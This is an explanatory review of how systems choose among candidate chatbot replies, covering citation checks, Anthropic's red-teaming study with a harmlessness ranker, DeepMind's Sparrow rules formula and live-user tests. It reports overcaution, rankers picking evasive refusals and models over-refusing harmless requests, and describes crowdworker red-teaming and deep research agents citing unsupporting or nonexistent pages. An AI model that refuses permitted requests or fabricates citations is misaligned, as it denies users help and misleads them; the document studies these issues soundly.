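The citation score combines whether the cited text fully supports the statement and whether all of it is relevant. Selection and training improved the score by almost the same amount, and much of their gains overlapped. With a weaker starting model, selection added only 1.6 points and training added 4.2. The ten candidates contained only 4.8 different citations on average, which limits what selection can do. Chuang and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4o, to judge the results, so the system wasn't grading its own choices. Because the statements stay the same, a false statement can get a better citation but can't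 be corrected.

Like LaMDA, other systems draft an answer first and then check whether sources support it. *VeriCite* (2025) splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the passages it cites, using an entailment model, a classifier that predicts whether one text follows from another. Using the same classifier for evaluation can inflate the results. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges this risk in its own tests, where one entailment model both selects the source passages and grades the citations.

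The need for such checks is clearest in deep research agents, which search many pages and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. In the first, from 2025, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. In the second, a later benchmark built from real user requests, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These figures describe whole systems, so they don't show how much any selection step contributed.

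Checking that a link works and is on topic catches few of these errors. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) reports that systems can score well on both checks while citing sources that don't support their claims. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (2026), summarising the same study, adds that accuracy fell further as agents made more tool calls, so searching for longer isn't a reliable remedy.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that 10% to 20% of claims in AI-written financial reports couldn't be verified from their citations. One report said a British investigation into Amazon ended in February 2024, but the government page it cited gave the date as 3 November. Another correctly reported that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion, but cited a page that never existed. A filter that checks whether citations support claims would rightly reject the first claim, but it would also reject the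 second, which is true. It would accept a false claim if the cited source repeated it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that traces a claim from its citation to the reliability of the source.

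## Anthropic's red-teaming study: showing the least harmful candidates

LaMDA's developers retrained the generator and added a ranker at the same time, so their results can't separate the two effects. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) came much closer to testing selection alone. The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, had crowdworkers attack the same language model with and without a ranker that picked the least harmful of 16 candidates. The version with the ranker was the hardest to defeat, but many of its replies were safe only because they avoided the question.

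### The same generator with and without selection

The researchers tested four kinds of assistant, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters:

- The plain model was a general language model with one sample conversation in its prompt, so that it would reply like a chatbot.
- The prompted model had 14 sample conversations in its prompt, showing a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.
- The selection version drew 16 candidates from the prompted model and showed the ones that a preference model scored as least harmful.
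- The trained version was the prompted model after reinforcement learning with the same preference model.

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attacks.

| Parameters | Plain | Prompted | Prompted, with selection | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 1,151 | 2,044 | 1,445 | 2,498 |
| 13 billion | 2,587 | 2,174 | 1,263 | 2,292 |
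| 52 billion | 1,414 | 17,739 | 1,273 | 3,081 |

The largest prompted model was attacked so many times because those attacks also supplied training data for the preference model. At each turn, the attacker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, and the preference model learned to score the other reply higher. It also learned from separate, friendly conversations in which people picked the more helpful reply.

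The attacker saw the two least harmful of 16 candidate replies when selection was used, and two ordinary samples when it wasn't. Because the same model generated the replies in both cases, the comparison is close to a direct test of selection.

Showing attackers two replies instead of one probably didn't distort the result much. If the attacker and the preference model always agreed about which reply is worse, the worse of two random replies would fall, on average, at the 33rd percentile of everything the generator might write, counting up from the most harmful. The worse of the best two out of 16 would fall at the 88th percentile (15/17). The improvement would be fairly similar in a chatbot that shows a single reply, where going from one sample to the best of 16 would raise the average from the 50th percentile to the 94th (16/17). The real shift must have been smaller, because people and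 preference models sometimes disagree.

Other differences between the two conditions are harder to dismiss. The researchers needed attacks on the prompted model before they could train the ranker, so at least some of those attacks came earlier, when workers had less practice. Selection also made replies slower. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which describes how Anthropic built these models, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mention raising workers' pay because of the delay. Nobody told the workers which model they were attacking, but they may have been able to tell from how long it took to reply.

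About 50 people made 80% of the attacks, so a few skilled or careless workers could have skewed the averages. Ganguli and colleagues controlled for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the worker's stated aim and the recruitment platform, and the main results held.

### Results by size

After each conversation, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4. Across all the models, they reported succeeding about 35% of the time. A preference model also scored every reply given the conversation so far, with higher scores meaning less harm, and the lowest score became the score for the conversation. The paper shows the averages in a chart but doesn't print the numbers.

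| Assistant | Success as rated by attackers | Minimum harmlessness score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | No clear trend with size | Little change with size |
| Prompted | About the same as plain | About the same as plain, but worse at 52 billion |
| Prompted, with selection | Lowest of the four, with no clear trend | Best at 2.7 and 13 billion, joint best at 52 billion |
| Reinforcement learning | Higher than with selection, with no clear trend | Improves with size and matches selection at 52 billion |

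The prompt made no discernible difference to attackers' success, so almost all of the selection version's advantage over the plain model came from choosing among candidates.

Larger models didn't make selection work noticeably better. The 52-billion-parameter system scored about the same as the smallest one. This is a little surprising, because the researchers paired each generator with a preference model of the same size, so the larger system had a more capable ranker as well as a more capable generator.

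Selection and reinforcement learning both aim for a high preference score, but selection adds computation to every message, while reinforcement learning adds it during training. If the two are equally safe at 52 billion parameters, the model trained with reinforcement learning is the better choice for a busy service.

Both methods raised the assistant's average harmlessness score, but many conversations still scored very low, so neither method made it reliably safe. In one published example, the version that used selection answered a harmful request at first and objected only as the requests got worse.

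### A score that chooses and grades

The harmlessness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because preference models trained on the same data were used both to select the replies and to grade the results. Selection would raise the grades even if the preference model's scores were meaningless. If it gave each reply a random but fixed number, picking the two highest-numbered replies out of 16 and then grading the conversation by the same numbers would still show a large improvement.

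The trained version has the same problem. Bai and colleagues split their data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and ran reinforcement learning against one of them. The two models gave the assistant similar scores at first, but later the model used in training scored it higher, a sign of over-optimisation. The tie at 52 billion parameters may therefore overstate the trained version's performance.

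The grading may also have been biased against the largest prompted model. Its transcripts contain the replies that attackers picked as more harmful, and the preference model was trained on those same choices to give such replies lower scores. That could explain why the prompted model scored worse than the plain one only at 52 billion parameters.

Attackers' own ratings avoid this circularity, so they are stronger evidence, and they favor selection, but they are noisy. Three reviewers re-rated 500 attacks on the largest prompted model and 500 on the largest trained one. Agreement beyond chance among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 out of 1, or 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Agreement was probably low partly because Ganguli and colleagues did not define "harmful", whereas DeepMind's Sparrow team later had testers try to make the bot break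 one specific rule.

The reviewers didn't re-rate any attacks on the selection version, so the evidence for its advantage over the prompted model is mainly the judgement of the people who attacked it.

The preference model also seems to score some kinds of harm as milder than others. In *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) sorted the released attacks by topic and compared the model's scores for those that attackers had given the top success rating. Conversations about private or safety-critical information scored as less harmful than conversations that were hateful or helped with malicious plans. A ranker with this bias could let through a reply that reveals someone's personal details but reject one that contains an insult.

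That finding rests on only 309 successful attacks involving such information, across all the models. Only 39 attacks of this kind, successful or not, targeted the selection version, so its good overall result is very weak evidence of how well it protects private information.

### Why the least harmful reply is often evasive

Ganguli and colleagues write that the selection version tended to be harmless by being evasive. They offer this as an impression and give no count of evasive replies.

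A comparison with LaMDA suggests why this happened. In LaMDA, a candidate gained nothing from being safer than the filter's threshold required, but ranking by harmlessness keeps rewarding extra caution. In the example below, someone asks how to get back at a flatmate who keeps eating their food. The replies and scores are invented, and higher is better in both columns.

| Candidate | Harmlessness | Quality |
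|---|---|---|
| A. "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." | 2.3 | 0.10 |
| B. "Label your shelf, and send him the bill for whatever goes missing." | 1.9 | 0.85 |
| C. "Hide his keys on the morning of an exam." | −1.2 | 0.70 |

With a safety threshold of 1, a system like LaMDA would remove C and show B. A system that ranks by harmlessness alone would show A, even though B is acceptable.

When the ranker favors evasive replies, drawing more candidates makes an evasive reply more likely. If 10% of the generator's replies to a message are evasive and the ranker always scores those highest, it picks an evasive reply whenever the candidates include at least one. With 16 candidates, that happens 1 − 0.9^16, or 81%, of the time, compared with 10% for a single reply.

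Anthropic's ranker was also trained on helpfulness, so it didn't necessarily put every refusal first. But Bai and colleagues found the two goals hard to combine. A preference model trained only on harmlessness choices did significantly worse than chance at predicting which reply people found more helpful, and the reverse was also true. Each model must have learned something that was misleading on the other task, presumably because doing what the user asks is usually good in a friendly conversation and bad in an attack.

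Training on both kinds of choice largely solved this, especially in big models. When the researchers gave harmlessness choices ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest preference model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion).

Mixing didn't fix another flaw in the harmlessness data. Attackers always continued with the worse reply, so the conversations got steadily more harmful and contained few examples of a very good answer to a harmful request. The preference model learned what to avoid, and a stock reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a high score. Bai and colleagues would have preferred the assistant to explain what was wrong with the request, or even talk the person out of it, which they compare to hostage negotiation. They recommend that other developers have people pick the better reply instead.

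The clearest examples of reduced helpfulness come from models trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from choosing among candidate replies. Many of the early trained models gave the same exaggerated answer to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in training, but people judging helpfulness alone still preferred models trained only to be helpful.

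Neither paper measures how helpful the selection version was in ordinary conversation. It probably lost helpfulness mainly on messages that sound harmful, because Anthropic's preference models didn't always score evasive replies higher. When the test question was how US presidential elections work, the models scored a detailed explanation with factual errors far higher than an apology and a suggestion to search Google, even though the researchers considered the apology the better answer.

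In a separate experiment, Bai and colleagues ranked candidates with a preference model trained only on helpfulness. People found the chosen replies more helpful as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 4, 16 and 64. The evasiveness therefore came from what the harmlessness ranker had learned to reward, rather than from selection itself.

### Later work on evasiveness

In a later study, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful reply to the more evasive one when both were equally harmless. An assistant trained to be both helpful and harmless still beat a purely helpful one on harmlessness, but by much less than Bai and colleagues had measured earlier. The researchers believe the new instruction caused the change. If so, much of the earlier lead came from crowdworkers favoring evasive replies. This may also explain some of the lead of the version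 that selected the least harmful candidates, although the later study didn't test that version.

The same paper introduced a new assistant that learned about harm from an AI's judgements instead of people's. The researchers describe it as "virtually never evasive", even when people were attacking it. Safety training therefore doesn't have to make an assistant evasive.

Current models still refuse harmless requests. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training often makes a model reject requests that merely look unsafe. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute this to innocent phrases in harmful training requests, because the model learns to refuse other requests that contain them. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which separated the refusal from the explanation that follows it, reports that stock refusals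 in the training data add to the problem.

Rankers still show the conflict that Bai and colleagues found. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), reward models trained only on harmlessness did best overall, but fell behind on tasks where a proper answer is better than a refusal. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) found that superficial features, such as an added apology, can affect the verdicts of language models used as safety judges. A ranker with this weakness might choose an apologetic reply over an equally safe one that answers the question.

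One remedy is to score the two qualities separately, as LaMDA did. *Safe RLHF* (2023) collected separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness and adjusted the balance between them during training, which worked better than a fixed mixture. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards the model for not refusing harmless prompts. It also rates refusals on a five-point scale, where offering a useful, safe alternative is much milder than shutting down the conversation. A ranker could use such a scale to separate B from A in the flatmate example.

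Developers increasingly train models directly to produce such alternatives. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider shift from bare refusals towards explanations and safer suggestions, and *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) is part of that shift. If the generator writes more candidates that are both safe and useful, a harmlessness ranker is less likely to choose an uninformative one.

The models in Anthropic's study date from 2022, so its results may not carry over to current ones. Researchers have since tested newer safety-ranking methods, such as Saffron-1, on current models. The study's attacks have also become fairly easy for models to resist. AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page lists a benchmark of 995 prompts from the study, tried on 81 models, and marks it as saturated, meaning that it no longer separates the best models. A fixed list of prompts is also an easier test than a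 person who adapts to each reply.

Evasive replies can still score well on tests of this kind. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming studies and found six ways of deciding whether a reply was harmful. One older rule counts an attack as failed if the reply contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry", "I can't" and "never". Under that rule, a reply that apologised and then gave the harmful answer would count as safe.

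## Sparrow: ranking by preference, rules and evidence

Anthropic's ranker gave each reply a single score, and the replies it chose were often evasive. DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, announced in September 2022, uses two scores. One estimates how much people would like a reply, and the other whether it breaks any of 23 written rules. The system multiplies the two scores and shows the highest-scoring of eight candidates. Some candidates come with a passage from a web search, so the ranking also determines whether the user sees evidence. Among answers with evidence, choosing from eight candidates raised the share of good answers by as much as 19 percentage points, with no change to the generator. It is much less clear how this choice affects rule-breaking when users try to make Sparrow break the rules.

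The rules are short instructions in plain English. Sparrow shouldn't make threats, insult people, give medical advice or pretend to be human, and it should stay on topic and avoid repeating itself. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022) calls the rules preliminary and describes Sparrow as a research model and proof of concept. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who worked on Sparrow, said it wasn't ready for public use.

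### From one message to eight candidates

Sparrow's generator starts from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Suppose a user writes, "My ankle has swollen up. What should I take for it?" The full version of Sparrow handles the message in four steps:

1. The generator writes four replies without searching.
2. It writes two search queries and sends them to Google. The system takes two results from each search and cuts each one to a passage of about 500 characters.
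3. The generator writes one reply for each of the four passages, with that passage in its input.
4. The reward models score all eight candidates, and the user sees the one with the highest combined score. If it came from a search, the passage appears beside it.

The four candidates with evidence draw on different passages, so they probably vary more than samples from a single input would. GopherCite's candidates had the same advantage.

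Sparrow uses its preference model, rather than a separate component, to decide when to show evidence. Annotators compared replies to the same message with and without evidence, and the model learned from their choices when a source makes a reply better. For example, an answer about the radius of the Earth needs evidence, but an answer to "How are you?" doesn't. On 631 conversation turns, Sparrow and the human raters agreed more than 90% of the time about whether a reply needed evidence.

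Because ranking decides whether a reply uses evidence, even the smallest version of the trained system needs two candidates, one with evidence and one without. The Sparrow team therefore compares versions of that generator with two and eight candidates, rather than one and eight.

### Multiplying preference by rule-following

The combined score of a candidate is

e^r / (e^r + e^m) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

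Here r is the candidate's preference score and m is an average preference score. For each of the n rules, p is the estimated probability that the candidate follows it.

The first factor is the Bradley–Terry formula again. It converts the preference score into the probability that a person would prefer this reply to an average one, which is 0.50 for an average reply and 0.73 for one that scores a point higher. This puts the score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that it can be multiplied by a probability.

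The second factor is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities, which is the nth root of the product of the n probabilities. If every rule has a probability of 0.99, the geometric mean is 0.99, however many rules there are. Without the root, a long list of rules would lower the score of every reply, including harmless ones.

Two candidates for the swollen ankle show how the factors interact. The replies and scores are invented, and all 23 rules enter the mean.

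| Candidate | Preference, relative to average | Preference factor | Rule factor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Take ibuprofen three times a day until the swelling goes down." | +1 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| B. "I can't give medical advice, but a pharmacist could tell you what's suitable." | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The classifier gives reply A a probability of 0.01 of following the rule against medical advice and 0.99 of following each of the other 22 rules. The 23rd root of 0.01 × 0.99^22 is about 0.81. Reply B gets 0.99 for every rule. A wins, even though the classifier is 99% sure that it gives medical advice against the rule.

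A would need to be only 0.45 points above average to beat B, and at that level 61% of people would prefer it to an average reply. But the preference factor can't exceed 1, so A's total can't exceed 0.81. A clean reply about 1.5 points above average scores higher than that, so no reply that breaks one rule this clearly can beat it.

Extra candidates help here because a clean reply needs to be only 0.4 points above average to beat A as it stands, and eight candidates are more likely than two to include such a reply. If the user's message leads nearly every candidate to give medical advice, there may be no such reply to choose.

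### Soft penalties and hard filters

LaMDA's threshold would have removed reply A. Sparrow's formula instead applies a penalty for breaking a rule, which a high preference score can outweigh. The size of the penalty depends heavily on how the system combines the rules. The table applies four methods to the same two replies.

| Method of combining the rules | Total for A (liked, breaks one rule) | Total for B (average, clean) |
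|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Geometric mean, as in Sparrow | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Lowest single probability | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Product, without the root | 0.01 | 0.40 |

The geometric mean is stricter than an ordinary average, but with 23 rules it is much closer to the average than to the lowest probability. As the list grows, a single low probability reduces the total less. With five rules, A's total would be 0.29 and B would win easily. With 100 rules, A's total would be 0.69. DeepMind hoped for a more complete set of rules, but adding rules would weaken every existing one unless the formula changed too.

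The ranking also depends on the classifier's confidence. A probability of zero for any rule makes the whole score zero, so in principle a single rule can disqualify a reply. But A would rank below B only if the probability that A keeps the medical rule fell to about 0.00016. Few classifiers are reliable at probabilities this low, and the difference between 0.01 and 0.0001 may reflect how the classifier was trained more than how bad the reply is.

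*FACES* (2026), a study of chatbots that give emotional support, compared several ways of combining scores on the same candidates. The researchers sampled five replies to each of 369 prompts, discarded badly formatted ones, and scored the remaining 1,829 on five dimensions. Each method then selected the top quarter. With an ordinary average, about 11 of the 457 selected replies (2.4%) had a critical failure. With the geometric mean or the lowest score, none did. The two quality measures were only 3% to 4% lower with the geometric mean than with the ordinary average. These results don't show that Sparrow's formula was strict enough, because one of five dimensions affects a combined score far more than one of 23 rules.

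A hard filter on every rule can reject many clean replies, because each check adds another chance of error. Suppose each rule's check wrongly rejects 1% of clean replies, and the errors are independent. With 23 rules, the filter would reject about 21% of clean replies, and at 5% per rule it would reject 69%. Under a soft penalty, a reply can still be chosen despite small doubts about many rules, which makes this approach attractive when the list is long and the classifiers are mediocre. The formula also always selects a reply, so when every candidate breaks a rule, the user gets the highest-scoring one instead of a fallback reply.

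A system could combine the two approaches by using a threshold for the few rules that matter most and a soft penalty for the rest, since repeating oneself is much less serious than threatening someone. The geometric mean, by contrast, gives all the rules equal weight.

The Sparrow team suggests that the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness should eventually be adjustable while the system is running. One simple way would be to square the rule factor. In the example, A would fall to 0.48 and B to 0.49, so B would narrowly win.

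OpenAI instead fitted the combination to data to make sure that the final reward ranked replies correctly. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) presents this as a difference from Sparrow. According to *AutoRule* (2025), OpenAI broke its policies into simple statements that are true or false of a reply, then fitted a weight for each one. If medical advice kept scoring higher than a proper refusal, fitting would increase the weight of the statements that distinguish the two. OpenAI used the resulting score for reinforcement learning, but a ranker could use the same approach to choose among finished candidates.

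### Evidence quality with the same generator

The Sparrow team tested three generators: Chinchilla with a prompt, the same model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after reinforcement learning. They ran each with few candidates and with eight, so readers can see the effect of selection on each generator. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the evidence supported it, much as in the GopherCite evaluation.

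The paper labels its margins of error, between 1 and 3.5 points, as 90% intervals, but they match one standard error, which covers only about 68%. The margins below are recalculated to cover 90%. The last column is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often a turn that needed evidence got an answer with good evidence.

| Generator | Candidates | Supported and plausible, when evidence was shown | Evidence shown when needed | Good evidence, all turns that needed it |
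|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, always searches | 1 | 61% ± 2 | 100% | 61% |
| Prompted | 1 | 70% ± 6 | 70% | 49% |
| Prompted | 8 | 71% ± 4 | 88% | 62% |
| Supervised | 1 | 57% ± 5 | 84% | 48% |
| Supervised | 8 | 76% ± 4 | 91% | 69% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 | 68% ± 4 | 87% | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8 | 78% ± 5 | 84% | 66% |

Selection raised the supervised model's rate by 19 points, far too much to be chance. The reinforcement-learned model gained 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6. The prompted model gained only one point, with a margin of error of 7, so selection appears to have had no effect on it.

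That last result is misleading, because a system can raise its rate of supported and plausible answers by withholding weak evidence. In the first two rows, the rate was 61% when the prompted model had to search every time and 70% when it could choose whether to search. But when it could choose, it showed evidence on only 70% of the turns that needed it, so users saw good evidence on about 49% of those turns instead of 61%. With eight candidates, the prompted model showed evidence much more often at the same quality, and the share of turns with good evidence rose by about 13 points.

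On this overall measure, selection added 21 points for the supervised model and 6 for the reinforcement-learned one, which started from two candidates. With eight candidates, the supervised model did at least as well as Sparrow itself, at 69% against 66%. Reinforcement learning therefore did little or nothing to improve evidence when there were eight candidates to choose from, much as OpenAI had found when it combined the two methods in WebGPT. Its use in Sparrow must be justified by its other effects.

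In its announcement, DeepMind gives 78% as Sparrow's success rate on factual questions, but that figure covers only answers for which Sparrow showed evidence. The rate is about 66% if we include the turns on which Sparrow should have shown evidence and didn't.

A reply without evidence isn't always a mistake. In 7% of the 631 turns, raters had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none. The Sparrow team examined these cases and found that in about half, the raters decided after reading the reply that it didn't need evidence. The rest included medical questions that Sparrow had rightly declined to answer, turns where the ranker chose a reply without evidence because the search results were poor, and labelling errors.

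Sparrow's rate was much lower when it had to cite something. On GopherCite's test questions from ELI5, a version of Sparrow that always searched and chose among four candidates scored 54%, compared with 59% for GopherCite choosing among 16. Each figure has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so the two are effectively tied, though Sparrow is a quarter of GopherCite's size. In direct comparisons on these questions, raters preferred Sparrow's answer to GopherCite's 63% of the time, with a 90% interval of 56% to 70%.

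Supported answers can still be false, as GopherCite's answer about Red Bull was. The Sparrow team therefore fact-checked answers from 200 ordinary conversations. They judged 82% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, compared with 63% for the prompted model without search. This difference combines the effects of search, training and selection, and the team was checking a system it had built. Among the testers, 69% called Sparrow trustworthy, compared with 54% for the prompted model. Showing evidence can make people trust a system more than it deserves, but in this small test trust rose slightly less than accuracy did.

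### Preference and rule-breaking

To measure preference, the Sparrow team showed raters three replies to the same message. One came from the version under test and the others from two prompted baselines, one that never searched and one that always did. With only two replies, raters might have chosen by whether a reply had a source, without reading closely. A version no better than the baselines would win about a third of the time. Selecting among eight candidates raised the preference rate for all three generators.

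In adversarial tests, each tester received one of 18 rules and tried to make the chatbot break it. They succeeded against Sparrow 8% of the time. According to DeepMind, the original prompted model broke the rules roughly three times as often. An outside summary, *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot*, puts that model's rate at 20%, or two and a half times Sparrow's.

Little of this improvement can be credited to selection. The prompted model had neither the training nor the eight candidates, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The Sparrow team attributes the higher preference rates to selection and the fall in violations to training. The version that combined reinforcement learning with eight candidates did best on both measures, so selection may have reduced violations a little too.

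Another chart compares versions of the trained model without evidence or selection. Silverton Consulting, which wrote about the project, read the best version's violation rate off the chart as about 7%, though it assumed that this version chose among eight candidates. If the reading is right, training alone brought violations down to about the level of the finished system. This is weak evidence, because the figure was read by eye and the model without search had fewer ways to go wrong.

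One possible reason for a small effect is that the ranking formula lowers a candidate's score by less than a fifth for a single broken rule, so a rule-breaking reply that people like can still win. Another is that a successful attack affects most of the candidates at once. The testers also chose their messages after seeing how the finished system replied, and kept going when something worked.

Ganguli and colleagues found the reverse in Anthropic's study, where attackers had least success against the version that used selection. But the rankers were different. Anthropic trained its ranker directly on which of two replies to an attack was less harmful. In Sparrow, the preference model has at least as much influence as the rules, and people trained it by choosing the replies they liked.

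### Separate rules instead of one idea of harm

Sparrow's classifier takes a conversation and the text of one rule as input and estimates whether the chatbot broke that rule. LaMDA's and BlenderBot's developers instead trained their classifiers to give one overall safety judgement. Because the rule is part of the input, Sparrow can check many rules with one network. Checking eight candidates against 23 rules takes 184 judgements.

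To test whether this breakdown helps, the Sparrow team collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted model. In about half, testers tried to make it break a specific rule, and in the rest they tried to make it say anything harmful. Two other people then judged every conversation against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements.

People agreed more about whether a conversation broke a rule when the rules were specific. Agreement beyond chance was 0.53 out of 1 on whether it broke any of the specific rules, and 0.37 on whether it broke the general one. A person can mostly tell whether a reply gives financial advice by reading it, without having to decide what counts as "harm".

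Testers who aimed at one rule were also more likely to make the model break it than testers who aimed at harm in general. The difference was especially large for rules such as the one against financial advice, which people seldom thought to test even though it was on the list in front of them.

The team then trained two classifiers on 70% of the 538 rule-specific conversations and tested them on the rest. Both predicted whether a conversation broke any rule. The general classifier learned to predict this directly, while the rule-specific one estimated a separate probability for each rule violation and used the highest as its prediction.

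The measure was AUC, the area under the curve that plots a classifier's hit rate against its false alarm rate. It equals the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen bad conversation a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

| Training data | Rule-specific classifier | General classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.81 | 0.69 |
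| All | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The rule-specific classifier did better with half the data than the general one did with all of it. Collecting this data requires people to provoke and read abusive text, so needing fewer conversations spares them some of that work. Some of the advantage may come from how the classifiers were designed, since the rule-specific one was trained to answer instructions in words, while the general one was a language model with a new output layer. The test set was also small, at about 160 conversations.

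The test is limited evidence about Sparrow's ranking because it counted only the worst violation, which corresponds to the lowest probability in the earlier table, so a single broken rule decided the result. Sparrow's ranker feeds the same estimates into a geometric mean, where the estimates for the other rules dilute the effect of a broken one. A better classifier therefore doesn't necessarily lead to a much safer choice of reply.

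*ENCORE* (2025) found a similar advantage with newer models. It rated replies on several safety rules separately and averaged the ratings for five of them. A Llama 3.1 8B reward model using five randomly chosen rules scored 84.3 on a set of safety comparisons, and choosing the five rules whose ratings were least scattered raised this to 87.3. Two reward models that gave a single score reached 66.6 and 82.7. The weaker one fell short almost entirely on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where it was right only 13.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% for the model using the five chosen rules. Separate rules can therefore help a ranker avoid needless refusals as well as catch bad replies.

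A list of rules can't cover every harm. Among 566 conversations in which testers looked for harm in general, at least 19 contained a kind of harm that none of the specific rules covered, either dangerous information or misinformation. The general rule is a poor basis for a classifier, but testing against it is a good way to find missing rules.

Writing rules and collecting judgements on them is slow. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* notes that Sparrow needed more than 14,000 conversations annotated by people, and uses judgements from a language model instead. *AutoRule* extracts the rules themselves from a model's written reasoning. It also notes that few companies publish their rules, which makes it hard for outsiders to compare them.

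### The rules that did not improve

Sparrow followed most rules better than the prompted model did, but it did no better on five: the rules against stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, microaggressions (small slights against a group) and insults. The Sparrow team suggests three causes.

Sparrow's search often found convincing web pages to support medical or financial advice, or even a stereotype, since the team didn't block forums. A passage from a health site makes reply A about the ankle more persuasive, but the reply still breaks the rule. The evidence can then raise the reply's score while the breach lowers it, and the formula gives the rule no extra protection.

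The team also collected less data on these rules, to protect the people who would have written and read it, so the classifier was probably weakest on some of the replies that mattered most.

The third cause is the preference scores. Many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules, and may have picked a reply without realising that it broke one. For example, a reply that suggests a dose of ibuprofen looks more helpful to someone with a swollen ankle than one that refers them to a pharmacist. The preference model then learns to reward the same breach that the rule model penalises. Teaching the preference raters the rules might fix this, but it would also make the two scores less distinct.

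Generating more candidates could make this third problem worse. If half the replies to a medical question break the rules by giving advice, and people prefer those replies, a set of eight candidates will nearly always include a well-written one that breaks the rules.

### Stereotypes across many replies

Some harms would remain even if Sparrow followed its rules perfectly. It could obey its rule against stereotypes in every conversation and still hardly ever mention a woman when people ask about notable scientists. The Sparrow team calls this kind of pattern a distributional harm, and LaMDA's filter would also have missed it.

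The researchers tested the model for stereotyping with three sets of questions. Winogender and Winobias contain sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two people, often identified by their jobs. BBQ gives a short description and then asks about people from different social groups. Some of its questions are ambiguous because the description doesn't settle the answer. The researchers counted how often the model's answers fit a stereotype and how often they went against one.

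All the versions tended towards the stereotype, and reinforcement learning made this worse, significantly on BBQ's ambiguous questions and slightly on Winogender. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* gives Winogender scores of 0.06 for Chinchilla and 0.10 for Sparrow, on a scale from −1, where every reply challenges a stereotype, to 1, where every reply reinforces one. If every reply did one or the other, these scores would mean that 53% of Chinchilla's replies and 55% of Sparrow's reinforced a stereotype.

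The same training had made Sparrow better at following its rules, so rule-breaking fell while bias rose. Earlier research outside dialogue had also found that measures against toxic text worsened biases that appear across many texts. The increase in bias might come from the preference scores, if people slightly favour the familiar answer, or it might arise because training made the model more confident in its most likely reply. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

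Selection could add to the problem, because Sparrow's ranker uses the same kinds of scores as its training did. If stereotyped replies consistently score slightly higher, picking the best of eight will strengthen the bias. This is a guess, because the team's bias results concern training.

A filter or ranker that evaluates one message at a time cannot correct such a bias. When a pronoun could refer to the doctor or the nurse, both readings are acceptable, and a rule that rejected one of them would be wrong about half the time. Finding the bias requires collecting replies to many comparable questions and counting how often each reading appears. An auditor would need about 400 replies to be reasonably sure that a 55 to 45 split wasn't chance.

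## MILABOT and Chai: ranking tested on live users

Most of the evidence so far comes from crowdworkers and paid testers. Two groups instead randomly assigned members of the public to different methods of choosing replies and recorded how they responded. In 2017, a University of Montreal team tested six methods on MILABOT, a chatbot for Amazon's Alexa speakers, and found no lasting difference between the best two. In 2023, Chai Research added best-of-N selection to an otherwise unchanged companion chatbot, and about 30% more new users came back on day 30. The Chai result is strong evidence that selection changes what people do, but much weaker evidence that the chosen replies were better or safer.

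### MILABOT: candidates from 22 models

MILABOT competed in the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university contest to build a spoken chatbot for small talk. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the 22 response models that supplied its candidate replies. Some filled in templates, some looked up facts, some retrieved old Reddit or newspaper comments, and others wrote new text. When a user mentioned having two rabbits, the candidates included "Hurrah! Two is a good number of rabbits", "Do you believe in love at first sight?" and "bye doggie". Such candidates vary far more than repeated samples from one generator, so there is more to gain from choosing well.

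A few replies, such as the answer to "What is your name?", took priority and skipped the ranking. A small neural network scored the rest, using 1,458 features of the conversation and the candidate. The team trained this network in five ways:

- **Crowdworker ratings.** The network learned from about 200,000 ratings of how appropriate a candidate was, from 1 to 5.
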